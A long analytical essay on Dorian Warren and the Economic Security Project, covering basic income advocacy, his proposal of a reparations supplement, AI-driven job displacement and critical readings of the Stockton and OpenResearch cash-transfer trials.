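# Dorian Warren, the Economic Security Project and the case for unconditional cash

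## Who Dorian Warren is and what the Economic Security Project set out to do

Dorian Warren is an American political scientist and community organizer. In December 2016 Warren, the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes and the organizer Natalie Foster launched the Economic Security Project (ESP), a US nonprofit that promotes regular, unconditional cash payments. Since 2019 it has also promoted action against monopolies. Warren still sits on ESP's board, but his main job is co-president, with Lorella Praeli, of Community Change, an anti-poverty organization in Washington, D.C., that works with more than 200 grassroots groups. They are also co-presidents of its political arm, Community Change Action.

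Warren came to cash payments from labor organizing and political science, not economics. According to a Ford Foundation profile, he grew up on the South Side of Chicago and walked his first picket line in second grade, when his mother, a public school teacher, went on strike. After earning a doctorate in political science at Yale, he worked as a union organizer for 7,000 hotel workers in Chicago. He then taught for over a decade at the University of Chicago and at Columbia, where he co-directed a program on labor law and policy, and he co-wrote the book *The Hidden Rules of Race*. He was a contributor and fill-in host on the cable network MSNBC and had his own digital show, *Nerding Out*. He was also a fellow of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and ESP introduced him by that title at its launch.

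In 2016 Warren returned to organizing as president of Community Change Action. He had earlier chaired the board of Community Change itself, and he became its president on November 7, 2018 (Bello, 2018, *Dorian Warren Steps into Role as President of Newly-Renamed Community Change*). He has therefore led another organization for nearly all of ESP's existence.

### What the terms mean

A *universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no income test or work requirement. A *guaranteed income* is a regular cash payment to people below some income level or in a chosen group, with no conditions on its use. Both are forms of *unconditional cash*, which recipients may spend freely and keep receiving without having to work or meet other requirements, such as sending their children to school.

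Take a couple with a baby and an income of $450,000 a year. On a podcast from late 2021, Denizen's *Guaranteed Income with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren*, the host Jenny Stefanotti gave $1,000 a month per person, or $500 for a child, as typical amounts in American UBI proposals. At those rates the family would receive $2,500 a month. From the expanded Child Tax Credit, the 2021 federal measure that paid most US parents up to $250 or $300 a month per child for half a year, it would receive nothing. Foster called that credit a guaranteed income for families with children and put its cutoff at $400,000, high enough by her count to take in 92% of parents. Where to draw such a line, she said, is "a political decision". (The contrast is less generous to the rich than it looks. Most UBI proposals rely on taxes, so this couple might well pay in more than it got out.)

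A targeted scheme can leave out poor families too. The Magnolia Mother's Trust, a pilot in Jackson, Mississippi, that ESP helped start, pays $1,000 a month for a year to Black mothers living in federally subsidized housing, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How the Economic Security Project Is Rallying Funders to Support Guaranteed Income* (2023). Mothers with the same earnings who live in unsubsidized housing are not eligible.

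### The launch

The three co-chairs launched ESP on December 8, 2016, a month after the presidential election, with a pledge of $10 million over two years for projects exploring how a basic income could work in the United States. More than 100 people signed its statement of belief, which Basic Income News printed in full. The signers included Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union.

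The signers declared that people need financial security and that cash "might be the most effective and efficient way to provide it". They argued that automation, globalization and financialization (the growing weight of finance in the economy) were changing the nature of work, and that this required rethinking how to guarantee economic opportunity. They committed only to research and experiment, and to encourage others to think through how recurring payments could work, who would pay for them and what the political path might be. They did not commit to a bill or a dollar amount.

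In his own launch statement, Warren said the founders believed they could end the "downward spiral" of working families by providing a "guaranteed basic income for every man, woman, and child", but that the precise way of delivering cash benefits needed more research. Although he called it "guaranteed", a payment to every man, woman and child is a UBI.

ESP was bolder the next day in an essay on its website, *The time has come to design, develop, and organize* (2016). It called recurring unconditional stipends a "shockingly effective" way to encourage work and improve health and education. It said that less than 1% of the money went to alcohol or drugs, and that in most studies recipients worked as much as before or more. It also argued that there was no need to wait for artificial intelligence to take jobs before acting. But ESP declined to back any one policy and offered four possibilities: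 an expanded negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold; dividends from a fee on carbon; government savings accounts for children; and "Social Security for all".

These designs are very different. A negative income tax would pay nothing to the couple on $450,000, and a savings account is not a regular payment at all. ESP's confidence about effects is also a little at odds with its openness about design. Whether people go on working when they receive cash plausibly depends on how large the payment is, how long it lasts and how fast it shrinks as earnings rise, all of which ESP had left open. It did limit its claim about work to stipends "at a modest level", which helps, but it didn't specify the level.

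Some critics objected before the research was done. The Washington Examiner's *Progressives push guaranteed income plan to woo working class* quoted Brad Todd, a Republican strategist, as saying that Americans value work and that Democrats who offered them a "nanny economy" would keep losing.

### The first six grants

The first grants totaled a little over half a million dollars, about a twentieth of the pledge. When it announced them, the Economic Security Project (2016) admitted it had "more questions than answers", and much of the money went to research.

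The Roosevelt Institute was to model how cash stipends would affect the whole economy and to study behavior and public opinion. The Niskanen Center, a libertarian think tank, was to work out ways the US could run a program of recurring payments. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money straight to poor households, was starting a 12-year basic income experiment in Kenya with about 26,000 recipients, and ESP's grant also covered research into what the results might mean for the US. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network took on the question of whether a city could put a price on carbon and use the proceeds to fund a basic income.

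Two of the grants funded political work. The Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group, was exploring campaigns to strengthen the safety net in ways that could lead to a UBI. The Alaska Group American Center was fighting cuts to the yearly dividend that all Alaskans receive from the state's Permanent Fund. That dividend is probably the nearest thing to a UBI in the country, though it arrives once a year and is not meant to cover anyone's living costs. ESP had a research budget, but it was also an advocate from its first week, since an organization devoted purely to finding out whether basic income works would have had little reason to pay for the fight in Alaska.

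ESP was also willing to fund people who wanted the same payment for different reasons. Will Wilkinson, then Niskanen's vice president for policy, explained the center's interest as a defense of open markets. He argued in the announcement by the Niskanen Center (2016) that markets dislocate workers, and that workers with no buffer may turn to leaders whose policies threaten economic freedom and growth. The Center for Popular Democracy wanted a UBI as one part of a stronger system of public provision. Both groups could agree to explore the idea, but it is much less clear that they could have agreed on which existing programs, if any, the cash should replace. Whether a poor family ends up better off depends on that choice. In its launch essay, ESP favored preserving the existing safety net.

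### What each founder brought

Hughes, who had been Mark Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard and had already supported GiveDirectly, used part of his Facebook fortune to fund ESP's launch. Foster had long experience of digital campaigning. The moderator of Aspen Institute's *The Guarantee* (2024), a talk about Foster's book, recounted that she had built the Sierra Club's first digital department, served as digital director of Organizing for America (the Democratic National Committee's group for rallying support behind President Barack Obama's agenda) and worked at MoveOn. Warren brought scholarship, ties to organizing groups and knowledge of the older history of basic income. He told Inside Philanthropy's *Who's Helping Push the Idea of a Basic Income* in 2019 that he had first encountered the idea as a graduate student, and he saw the task as "recovering the lost roots" of the American discussion,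 especially among Black activists and thinkers of the twentieth century. He had also written a policy brief on basic income for the Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of Black-led organizations.

Accounts of ESP's origins differ. Inside Philanthropy traced it to conversations about automation among successful people in Silicon Valley, and its early backers included Google.org and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The co-chairs replied that social justice had been part of the project from the start. The founding documents contain some support for both accounts. The statement of belief mentions automation but not race, while the launch essay has a passage on Black and brown Americans for whom the postwar economy "never worked".

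The tech money drew suspicion from the left. In 2018 the media critic Douglas Rushkoff called UBI "hush money" and argued that the tech elite liked it because it distracted from deeper reform of digital capitalism. That may be true of some donors, but it fits ESP less well after 2019. Economic Security Project's *Timeline* records that Hughes publicly called for the breakup of Facebook that year and that a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund followed.

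Most of what can be tied to Warren personally in these years is public argument. On January 16, 2018, he spoke at Stanford with Mia Birdsong, a senior fellow at ESP, and greeted new enthusiasts for UBI with "Welcome 50 years later, to the party", as Stanford Politics (2018) reported. He was referring to Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1967 call for a guaranteed income. At the same event he said of guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income that "nobody has the political power to win right now". He argued for building a movement and said he would vote for either policy if the movement existed, a position that many supporters of basic income would resist. The two policies are often rivals because a job guarantee pays people for working, while a basic income pays them regardless.

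Warren told Inside Philanthropy that by 2019, donors who had not yet committed money were asking him about the work. Foster recalled on the Denizen podcast that she, Warren, Hughes and their staff had commissioned white papers and studied Alaska's dividend before deciding that the idea had to "move off of paper and into a city". By her account, she was the one who met Michael Tubbs, the mayor of Stockton, California, at a conference and began planning the Stockton pilot.

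### From co-chair to board member

When Warren became co-chair, ESP was not yet a corporation. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Hopewell Fund* (2020) describes ESP as late as November 2020 as a project of the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that acted as its legal and financial host. ESP's own corporation dates from the same year. Warren was still using the title of co-chair in late 2021. In October 2022, Economic Security Project's *This movement — and our team — is growing* (2022) presented him, Hughes, Foster, Felicia Wong of the Roosevelt Institute and Aisha Nyandoro, who created the Jackson pilot, as founding members of the organization's first formal board.

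The 2026 staff page of the Economic Security Project (ESP) lists Hughes as board chair, Warren and Foster as board members and co-founders, and Taylor Jo Isenberg as executive director. ESP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists Warren as unpaid board secretary, working one hour a week for ESP and one for related organizations. Hughes worked the same hours, while Foster, then the paid president, worked 36 hours a week for ESP. An earlier filing in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*, a record of ESP's political arm, reports $18,400 in pay to Warren from a related organization.

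Warren and Praeli signed Community Change's *Annual Report 2025* as co-presidents, and Community Change Action's *Leadership* page still listed them as co-presidents in July 2026. Warren also advises Rx Kids, a Michigan program that gives cash to expectant mothers and babies.

### How much money ESP gave

It is hard to establish whether ESP kept its $10 million promise on time. LittleSis' *Economic Security Project* reproduces a statement from around 2019 claiming more than $10 million in "direct, aligned and in-kind support". That is a looser measure than grants, and "aligned" support may well include money other donors gave to the same causes.

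Later totals are larger. In October 2022 ESP said it had directly invested over $25 million in research, pilots, campaigns, new organizations and cultural projects. Four months later, Inside Philanthropy reported more than $15 million for guaranteed income since 2017. The two figures are compatible if the first includes the anti-monopoly work, and the difference happens to equal the size of the Antimonopoly Fund. But Economic Security Project's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021 shows that the new corporation made only $562,100 of grants in 2020 and 2021 combined. Much of the $25 million must therefore have gone through other channels, presumably the Hopewell Fund, or been spent on something other than grants.

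The corporation gave another $2.28 million in 2023 and $1.67 million in 2024. By then, grants made up about a sixth of its spending and staff costs more than half. When ESP asked the public for donations in 2016, it promised that every dollar would go to the most interesting projects it could find. By 2024 it had 37 employees and ran its own campaigns.

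## Racial inequality, automation and an extra payment for Black Americans

Warren's most distinctive proposal predates ESP. On August 1, 2016, the Movement for Black Lives released a platform that called for a UBI for all Americans, plus an additional amount for Black Americans as reparations. Warren wrote the policy brief on that demand, and BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, reprinted the relevant section. He restated the proposal in a 2017 essay for ESP, *A Universal Basic Income +*. His Universal PLUS Basic Income would match most UBI proposals, except that Black Americans would receive a "pro-rated, additional amount" over a specified period. Warren gave no dollar figure for either payment, though in the brief he wanted the base payment to be livable and to go to every adult.

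### The argument

Warren began with existing inequality in the labor market, where Black unemployment runs at about twice the white rate. He wrote that this is true at nearly every level of education, and in a 2016 interview with the journalist Janell Ross, which appears on Portside as *What a Black Lives Matter Economic Agenda Looks Like*, he said the ratio had held for more than 40 years. If schooling explained the gap, it should mostly disappear among people with the same degree, so discrimination is the obvious candidate for the rest. The researcher S. Michael Gaddis compared otherwise identical résumés and found that graduates of elite private universities with "Black-sounding" names got callbacks about as often as state-university graduates with "white-sounding" ones. The economist William Darity cited the study at a workshop written up by the Joint Center, a think tank focused on Black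 communities. Warren objected in the brief to the Earned Income Tax Credit because it pays only people who work, and so does little for people whom employers turn away.

He wrote that Black Americans and other disadvantaged groups will probably "bear the brunt" of the insecurity, however much work changes.

Warren based the claim to an extra payment on history, counting 25 decades of slavery, 10 of Jim Crow and only 5 since the civil rights movement. Over that time, he argued, Black Americans helped build wealth that the nation owns in common, including its infrastructure and its banking, legal and patent systems, but never got access to their share. His figures are rounded but fair. In his 2018 talk, according to Stanford Politics, he counted from 1607. Counting from 1619, when the first recorded Africans reached Virginia, still gives almost 25 decades to the end of the Civil War.

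If a country's wealth is a joint product, everyone has a claim on it, which supports an equal dividend for all. Only a second argument supports the supplement: that a group has a further claim if it helped produce the wealth and others kept the returns. If the supplement repays this debt, the time limit makes sense, since a debt ends once it is paid. But counting decades doesn't establish how large the debt is or how many years of payments would settle it.

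Warren also thought the combination could win, although his essay opened by calling UBI and reparations two of the most unpopular ideas in American politics. He described a "grand bargain with white America" that would benefit everyone, and Black Americans "slightly more". Black Americans already supported redistribution more than other Americans did, and he reported that early polling and focus groups on UBI showed the same pattern. He therefore thought a campaign might build political will in Black communities and across racial lines. He added that the proposal would at least be a stronger opening bid.

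Warren presented these ideas as inherited from earlier activists. In its 1966 platform, the Black Panther Party said the federal government was obligated to give every person "employment or a guaranteed income". King called for a guaranteed income in his last book. Quartz's *Martin Luther King Jr. was decades ahead of his time* dates the book to 1967, not 1968 as Warren's essay implies. On the Denizen podcast in 2021, Warren also cited the National Welfare Rights Organization, a group led by poor Black women, and said he thought its members had pushed King on the issue. The group demanded "decent income as a right" in 1967, according to New America's *A Universal Basic Income Would Set the Terms of a Progressive Agenda*. King and the Panthers also wanted full employment, so the tradition Warren claims does not favor cash over jobs.

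### Who would gain, and who would pay

Warren called his design *targeted universalism*, meaning a policy that benefits everyone and is designed to reach those in greatest need. He told Ross that means-tested programs lack the broad support they need to survive. Supposedly universal programs, such as the Social Security Act and the GI Bill, he said, excluded people by race and gender in their wording or in practice.

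The supplement fits this idea awkwardly because it would be based on race rather than need, so a Black surgeon would receive it but a white cleaner would not. In the same interview, Warren himself criticized Donald Trump for conflating "black" and "poor" and pointed out that millions of Black Americans are middle-class or better off. The supplement therefore has to be justified as reparations, and the base payment has to be the means of reaching the poor.

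An equal payment can do a good deal to narrow the racial income gap by itself. Suppose two people earn $80,000 and $50,000, and the government taxes each at 10% and splits the proceeds equally. It collects $13,000 and gives each person $6,500. The higher earner pays $8,000 in tax and so loses $1,500 overall, while the lower earner pays $5,000 and gains $1,500. In general, when the proceeds of a flat tax are split equally, a person gains the tax rate times the amount by which their income falls below the average. White Americans earn more on average than Black Americans, which is why Warren could say that even an equal payment might disproportionately benefit Black Americans.

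Now let the lower earner be Black and add a supplement of $1,000 a year. The result depends on where the money comes from.

| | Earner on $80,000 | Earner on $50,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Equal payment only | $78,500 | $51,500 | $27,000 |
| Supplement out of the same tax | $78,000 | $52,000 | $26,000 |
| Supplement out of other money | $78,500 | $52,500 | $26,000 |

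The gap shrinks by the same amount either way, but the white earner pays $500 toward the supplement in the third row and nothing in the fourth. Warren's brief suggests the fourth, since he wanted to fund the supplement with savings from cutting spending on criminal justice institutions. For the base payment, he listed higher taxes on the wealthy, a carbon tax, a tax on financial transactions, or a dividend from a commonly owned asset such as oil, with Alaska's fund as the precedent.

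"All would benefit" is still not literally true in cash terms. The white earner on $80,000 loses money in every version of the example, and a Black earner on the same salary would lose $500 even if outside money funded the supplement. But the promise is closer to true than this two-person example suggests, because a few very high incomes pull the national average above what a typical person earns. Most people, including most white Americans, would therefore come out ahead even under a flat tax, and more so if the rich paid a higher rate. The richest white Americans would pay for these gains.

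### Would either side take the bargain?

The survey evidence is more encouraging for the base payment than for the supplement. *How Martin Luther King Jr. was a trailblazer* reports that majorities of white Americans backed a UBI in two out of three surveys, but that those who scored high on racial resentment, a scale researchers use to measure anti-Black prejudice, did not. They were responding to a UBI without an extra payment for Black Americans, and adding one seems very unlikely to win them over. It might also lose some of the white supporters. Warren's fallback, that the supplement is a good opening bid, only works if the supplement doesn't reduce support for the base payment before the bargaining starts.

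Supporters of reparations also have reasons to hesitate over Warren's supplement. Darity, Craemer and colleagues (2024), in *Black Reparations in the United States, 2024*, define reparations as a program of "acknowledgment, redress, and closure" and address the claims of Black Americans whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States. Warren's supplement would go to "Black Americans", and he did not say whether that includes, for example, a recent immigrant from Nigeria. A payment openly called reparations could count as acknowledgment, but "slightly more" looks small as redress. Gennetian, Gibson-Davis and Darity, in *A framework and policy case for black reparations to support child well-being*, estimate that giving each household between $103,000 and $122,000 in wealth could help narrow the racial gaps in finishing high school and going to college. At $1,000 a year, the amount in my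 illustration's table, one recipient would need more than a century to collect $103,000.

A state would also struggle to do this alone, although Warren's brief allows for state programs. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty policy group, argues that local reparations efforts will stay limited in scale and impact without federal action.

### The courts

In the brief, Warren wrote that a federal program would need a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The supplement would also need to survive a court challenge, which it probably wouldn't under current law.

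Since *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), federal programs that classify people by race have faced strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Remedying specific, identified discrimination can qualify as such an interest, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989) that remedying the general effects of discrimination in society does not. The Court upheld that distinction in its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. Warren's argument from the count of decades covers the whole society over four centuries, so it is close to the kind of justification the Court has rejected.

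In 2021 Congress approved debt relief for farmers from racial minorities, a policy somewhat like the supplement. Federal judges in several states blocked the payments, and Congress repealed the program the next year. Basing the supplement on descent from enslaved people instead of race might not avoid the legal problem, because in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the Supreme Court treated ancestry as a proxy for race. These obstacles don't affect the equal base payment, which could go ahead without the supplement.

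### Jobs, power or cash

Warren presented the proposal in "Reparations and Basic Income", an essay for Boston Review's spring 2017 forum on basic income. The legal scholar Brishen Rogers, whose lead essay had opened the forum, answered him in a closing reply. Rogers agreed that everyone should have an unconditional right to be free from basic economic insecurity, and that race neutrality does not lead to racial justice. But he disagreed about where to start, arguing that a basic income cannot substitute for health care, housing and childcare, and that without sound social insurance it might do more harm than good. He wanted a multiracial movement to win better public services and wage laws first, then a new model of collective bargaining, a public job guarantee and cash benefits for parents, and only then a generous basic income.

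Rogers added that he had chosen many of these policies because they would disproportionately benefit Black and Latino workers. Warren used the same reasoning to support an equal payment. But in his interview with Ross, Warren named the National Labor Relations Act, the Social Security Act and the Fair Labor Standards Act among the laws that had excluded people by race and gender. These laws are the foundations of American collective bargaining, social insurance and wage regulation, so anyone who wants to begin with those institutions has to explain why they would include everyone this time. Cash does not guarantee inclusion either. Warren recalled on Denizen that southern states did their best to keep Black women off welfare. A payment to everyone would at least give officials fewer grounds for refusal.

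On services, Rogers seems to me to have the better of it.

The philosopher Shelby (2017), in *A Blow to Ghettoization*, largely agreed with Rogers that basic income is insufficient without stronger public benefits and more bargaining power for workers. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Universal Basic Income, Racial Justice, Climate Justice*, backed Warren's version of basic income but warned against any version that replaces programs such as unemployment assistance and food stamps. In his brief, Warren called UBI an improvement on "portions" of the safety net and criticized the restrictions on food stamps, but he did not say whether food stamps should continue.

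According to the Joint Center, Darity sees no need to choose between a UBI and a federal job guarantee, but would pick the job guarantee if he had to. He expects employers to treat a UBI as a subsidy and go on paying low wages, whereas a public job at decent pay would force them to compete for workers. His claim about the subsidy is open to question. A benefit that people get only by working can push wages down by drawing more of them into low-paid jobs, but a UBI also goes to people who turn those jobs down. His argument for public jobs is stronger, and it bears directly on Warren's starting point, because a government that must hire anyone who applies gets around employers who discriminate. A job guarantee does nothing, though, for people who cannot work.

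In October 2026, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a job guarantee with pay of at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

Warren is hard to place in this dispute. In the 2016 brief he wrote that no other policy would be "of sufficient scale" to end the economic inequities afflicting Black communities. But when Ross asked him that month which three demands he would give the next president, he named a federal and state jobs program, the right of workers to organize, and reparations. Basic income is on that list only if it counts as part of reparations, where the Movement for Black Lives had put it. By 2018 he was saying he would vote for either guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income if a movement could win one. He and Rogers agree that the obstacle is a lack of power, but Warren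 hoped that a campaign for cash might be the best way to build that power, which Rogers doubts.

### Automation and AI

Warren treats automation as another reason for cash, never the main one. He wrote in 2017 that one need not worry only about future trends to think that a UBI would help Black Americans today. At Stanford, he noted that King had worried about automation long before the current debate.

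The evidence that Black workers would "bear the brunt" of automation is suggestive. Morial, in *Automation Threatens the Future of Black Workers in America*, cited a forecast that AI would disrupt 4.5 million Black workers' jobs and that Black workers were 10% more likely than others to lose a job to automation. Darity's explanation was that discrimination crowds Black workers into low-paid jobs that machines can do. But the forecast predates the current generation of AI, which threatens a different mix of jobs. This weakens Warren's premise less than it weakens the forecast, because people with smaller savings and worse odds of being rehired suffer more from a layoff, whichever jobs are lost.

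Natalie Foster made a similar argument on Denizen in 2021. She said some people in the UBI debate based their case on automation and AI, but "you don't need to predicate this on a future concern", because low and unstable pay was reason enough. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), a contributor's article for BIEN, agreed that the strongest case never depended on predicting that jobs would disappear, but argued that AI was now changing the labor market faster than welfare states could handle. In May 2026, US employers announced 97,006 job cuts and cited AI for 38,579 of them. The AI count relies on employers' own explanations, and some companies may be cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do.

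Semafor reported in April 2026 that Elon Musk was calling for a "universal high income" and that Sam Altman endorsed a similar concept. Foster was wary of leaving the matter to such people. She told The New Republic, for its 2025 article *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*, that a few powerful companies were shaping AI's future, and that the country needed policy for concentrated markets as well as social policy. She described cash as a "trampoline" that lets people jump up and live on their own terms.

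ESP set out its position in April 2026 in Becky Chao's brief, *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026). Chao proposed an income floor for displaced workers, but warned against using cash to justify displacing them or to shut them out of decisions about AI. She also discussed an "AI dividend", modeled on Alaska's oil dividend, that would compensate people for the data behind AI models. In an accompanying update, *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026), ESP listed cash for people in "labor market transition" among its "no-regret" ideas.

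These are the views of Foster, Chao and ESP. Warren's statements concern automation. The AI dividend resembles his argument from shared wealth, since both treat a private fortune as partly the product of everyone's contributions. The floor for displaced workers is further from his proposal, because displaced workers once had jobs and Warren's case began with Black Americans whom employers had never hired.

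## Why attach no conditions, and what the Stockton pilot showed

American aid to poor families usually comes with conditions. Food stamps can be used only for groceries, and since 1996 most parents on cash welfare have had to work or prepare for work. Warren made his fullest case against such conditions on Denizen, and his argument there was mostly moral. The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED), the California pilot that ESP helped fund, was partly meant to persuade people who might not share his moral views. Its organizers hoped to convince "supporters and skeptics alike" that poverty comes from a lack of money rather than a lack of character.

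### Warren's argument

Warren said Americans tend to attach dignity only to paid work, and he asked, "What if we attach it to our personhood?" If people have dignity simply because they are people, nobody should have to earn a basic income or lose it for not working.

He added what he called a feminist argument. Looking after children, old people and people with disabilities is vital work, but the country pays little or nothing for it because of who does it. *Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021), a report on SEED's first year, describes a nursing assistant in her 60s, under the pseudonym Sarah, whose brother had a brain injury. When his symptoms were bad, she stayed home with him, sometimes for a week, and lost the wages.

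These two arguments don't fit together perfectly. If cash compensates women for care, it is a kind of wage, and people who look after nobody haven't earned it, yet unconditional cash goes to them too. A carer's allowance would match the money to the work more closely, but someone would have to check on Sarah and her brother. Unconditional cash can make unpaid hours of care easier to afford without that check.

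Warren credited the National Welfare Rights Organization and its leader, Johnnie Tillmon, with seeing this first. They resented the paternalism of the welfare program of their day, and they stressed how much unpaid care fell on poor women, according to New America. (Warren dated their demand for a guaranteed income to the early 1960s, which is a few years too early.)

He also argued that Americans' ideas about who deserves help depend on race, class and gender. He cited Ronald Reagan's "welfare queen" and accused Senator Joe Manchin of assuming that poor white people in West Virginia would spend free money on drugs. New America's article reports that states with a larger share of Black residents pay lower welfare benefits and impose harsher first penalties for breaking the rules. Many of those states are also poor and conservative, so race may not explain the whole pattern.

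Warren's reply to the worry that people would spend the money on drugs and alcohol was "so what? Because that's called freedom." He said you either believe in freedom or you are a paternalist. But someone can value an adult's freedom and still want money meant for a child to reach the child. The practical case against conditions seems stronger. A family can lose several benefits at once over a missed appointment or an incomplete form, so conditions also shut out people who meet them.

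The dispute over conditions continues. In *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, Santens (2026), an advocate of basic income, attacked a plan for pilots that the former House speaker Paul Ryan was promoting. According to Santens, the plan would control what recipients buy, require certain behavior and monitor people weekly.

### How SEED worked

ESP was already talking to several cities when Foster met Mayor Michael Tubbs and settled on Stockton. Tubbs, then 27, announced the pilot in the fall of 2017 and promised it would add to existing benefits, not replace them. He told New America he saw no risk, because even if the project failed, "families got $6,000 a year".

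The mayor's office, the Reinvent Stockton Foundation and ESP ran SEED together. Donors covered its whole $3 million budget, including $1 million from ESP, according to the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023), the final paper on the pilot, acknowledges that ESP and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation also helped pay for the evaluation. ESP was funding research on its own cause, which is a reason to treat the results with some care, although the evaluators did publish a plan for their analysis in 2019.

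Any adult in Stockton could take part, whatever their own income, if they lived in a neighborhood where the median household income was no more than the city's median of $46,033. The evaluators mailed invitations to 4,200 randomly chosen households in 42 census tracts and let each household decide who would answer. They received 478 usable applications, then randomly assigned 131 people to the payments and 200 to a comparison group. The usual figure of 125 recipients leaves out a few reserves, whom SEED added in case others became gravely ill. Of the 125, 25 had agreed to tell their stories publicly, and the evaluators kept them apart from the core research sample of 100.

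Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but only among people who had replied to the letter, and about 89% of households had not. Some thought it was a scam. Others feared losing benefits, even though SEED obtained waivers from local agencies and set up a fund to reimburse losses.

Recipients got $500 on a prepaid debit card around the 15th of each month, starting in February 2019. SEED planned to pay for 18 months but paid for 24, until January 2021. Nearly half the payments went out after the pandemic had started, although Foster said on Denizen that the pilot "ran right up until the pandemic" and that all its data came from before the pandemic.

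### The first year

The clearest result was in people's ability to cover emergencies. At the start, a quarter of each group said they could cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or a card they would pay off in full. A year later, 52% of recipients and 28% of the comparison group said they could.

Recipients also reported less distress. Their average score on a standard questionnaire about anxiety and depression, which runs from 10 to 50, fell from 21.3 to 18.4, while the comparison group stayed at about 21. A score under 20 means a person is probably well. The effect was small but statistically significant once West and Castro adjusted for each person's starting score.

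SEED's central hypothesis was that steady cash would smooth out people's incomes. The evaluators measured this by dividing the typical monthly swing in a person's income by their average income. In the first-year report, the result was 46% for recipients and 68% for the comparison group. In the final paper, the figures were 19% and 26%, a much smaller gap.

Most of that gap follows from arithmetic. If someone averages $2,000 a month with swings of $520, or 26%, adding a fixed $500 raises the average to $2,500 and leaves the swings at $520, so volatility drops to 21% even if the person changes nothing. This assumes that recipients counted the payment as income, as the evaluators seem to have done. A steady payment is supposed to have this effect, so the result doesn't count against SEED, but it shows little that is new.

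Of the spending recorded on the debit cards, 37% went to food, 23% to general merchandise, 11% to utilities and less than 1% to tobacco and alcohol. But recipients moved about 40% of the money off the card, often to pay rent in cash or because they distrusted the card, and nobody tracked what happened to it. Even complete records would not show what the payments effectively funded, because someone who buys groceries with the card has more of their wages left for everything else, including alcohol.

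SEED became famous for its effect on work. Full-time employment rose 12 points among recipients, from 28% to 40%, and 5 points in the comparison group, from 32% to 37%. The recipients' gain was more than twice as large, so Foster could say that they found full-time work at "double the rate". The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank that doubted the result, reported that Tubbs wanted to "scream that from the mountaintops".

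But the difference between the two rises is 7 percentage points, or about nine people out of 125 (seven out of the core sample of 100). The recipients had started 4 points behind, so after a year they were only 3 points ahead.

Cash could plausibly help people find jobs. In *Experiment in guaranteed income leads to more work and better health*, Castro Baker told CBS News that many people who qualified for full-time work could not afford to miss a single shift to apply for it. One recipient, Kent, told interviewers he had quit a job to take an internship because he knew the $500 was coming. Accounts like his show that cash can help in this way, but they don't measure how often it does.

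The final paper did not confirm the jobs result. West and Castro used a broader measure that counted part-time workers, stay-at-home parents and caregivers as employed. Recipients did somewhat better on it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test covered only 46 recipients and 65 non-recipients, so a difference would have had to reach roughly 13 points to be significant. SEED was too small to show whether $500 a month makes people work a little more or a little less.

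West and Castro reported no significant difference in work and argued that this mattered because so many people expect cash to make recipients idle. Evidence for Action's public summary, the *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023), claimed that the money "led to shifts from unemployed to employed", which West and Castro's paper doesn't support.

### The second year

Most of the measured benefits faded in the pandemic year. Volatility was 22% for recipients and 25% for the comparison group, too close to tell apart. In February 2021 about half of recipients could cover a $400 emergency, much as before, but the comparison group had risen to about 40%, and by August the two were level. The gap closed because the comparison group caught up, not because recipients fell back, and federal stimulus checks are an obvious possible reason.

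The distress results are harder to interpret. Recipients still scored better than the comparison group in February 2021, at 20.3 against 23.1. But West and Castro held the February 2020 scores constant in their test, so they were in effect checking whether the gap had grown during the second year, and it had not. Six months after the payments ended, recipients scored slightly worse, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

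West and Castro reported one significant health benefit during the pandemic, better physical functioning. But their table shows a lower average for recipients than for the control group, 68.9 against 70.3, on a scale where higher means healthier, so either the reported benefit or the table must be wrong.

Many people also dropped out of the study. By the end, the evaluators were still reaching about 55% of recipients and only 35% of the comparison group. They found no link between dropping out and which group people were in, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. Castro told CalMatters (2023) that the second year "showed us some of those limits" of $500 a month. He may well be right, but with so many people missing, the second-year data are weak evidence for any conclusion.

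### Larger and later trials

OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab founded by Sam Altman, ran a much stronger test. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) covers 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty level. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment equalled about 40% of the average household's income. At the end, 96% of participants were still answering surveys.

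Recipients worked less than the control group. The share in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower, and their household income was about $3,200 lower. Recipients were paid $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year, so each extra dollar reduced their own income by 16 cents and household income by 28 cents. After that reduction, households were still about $8,200 a year better off.

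The extra time went mostly to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, which counts against the idea that cash would free people to care for others. But OpenResearch reported in 2025 that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, so care may have improved without taking more hours.

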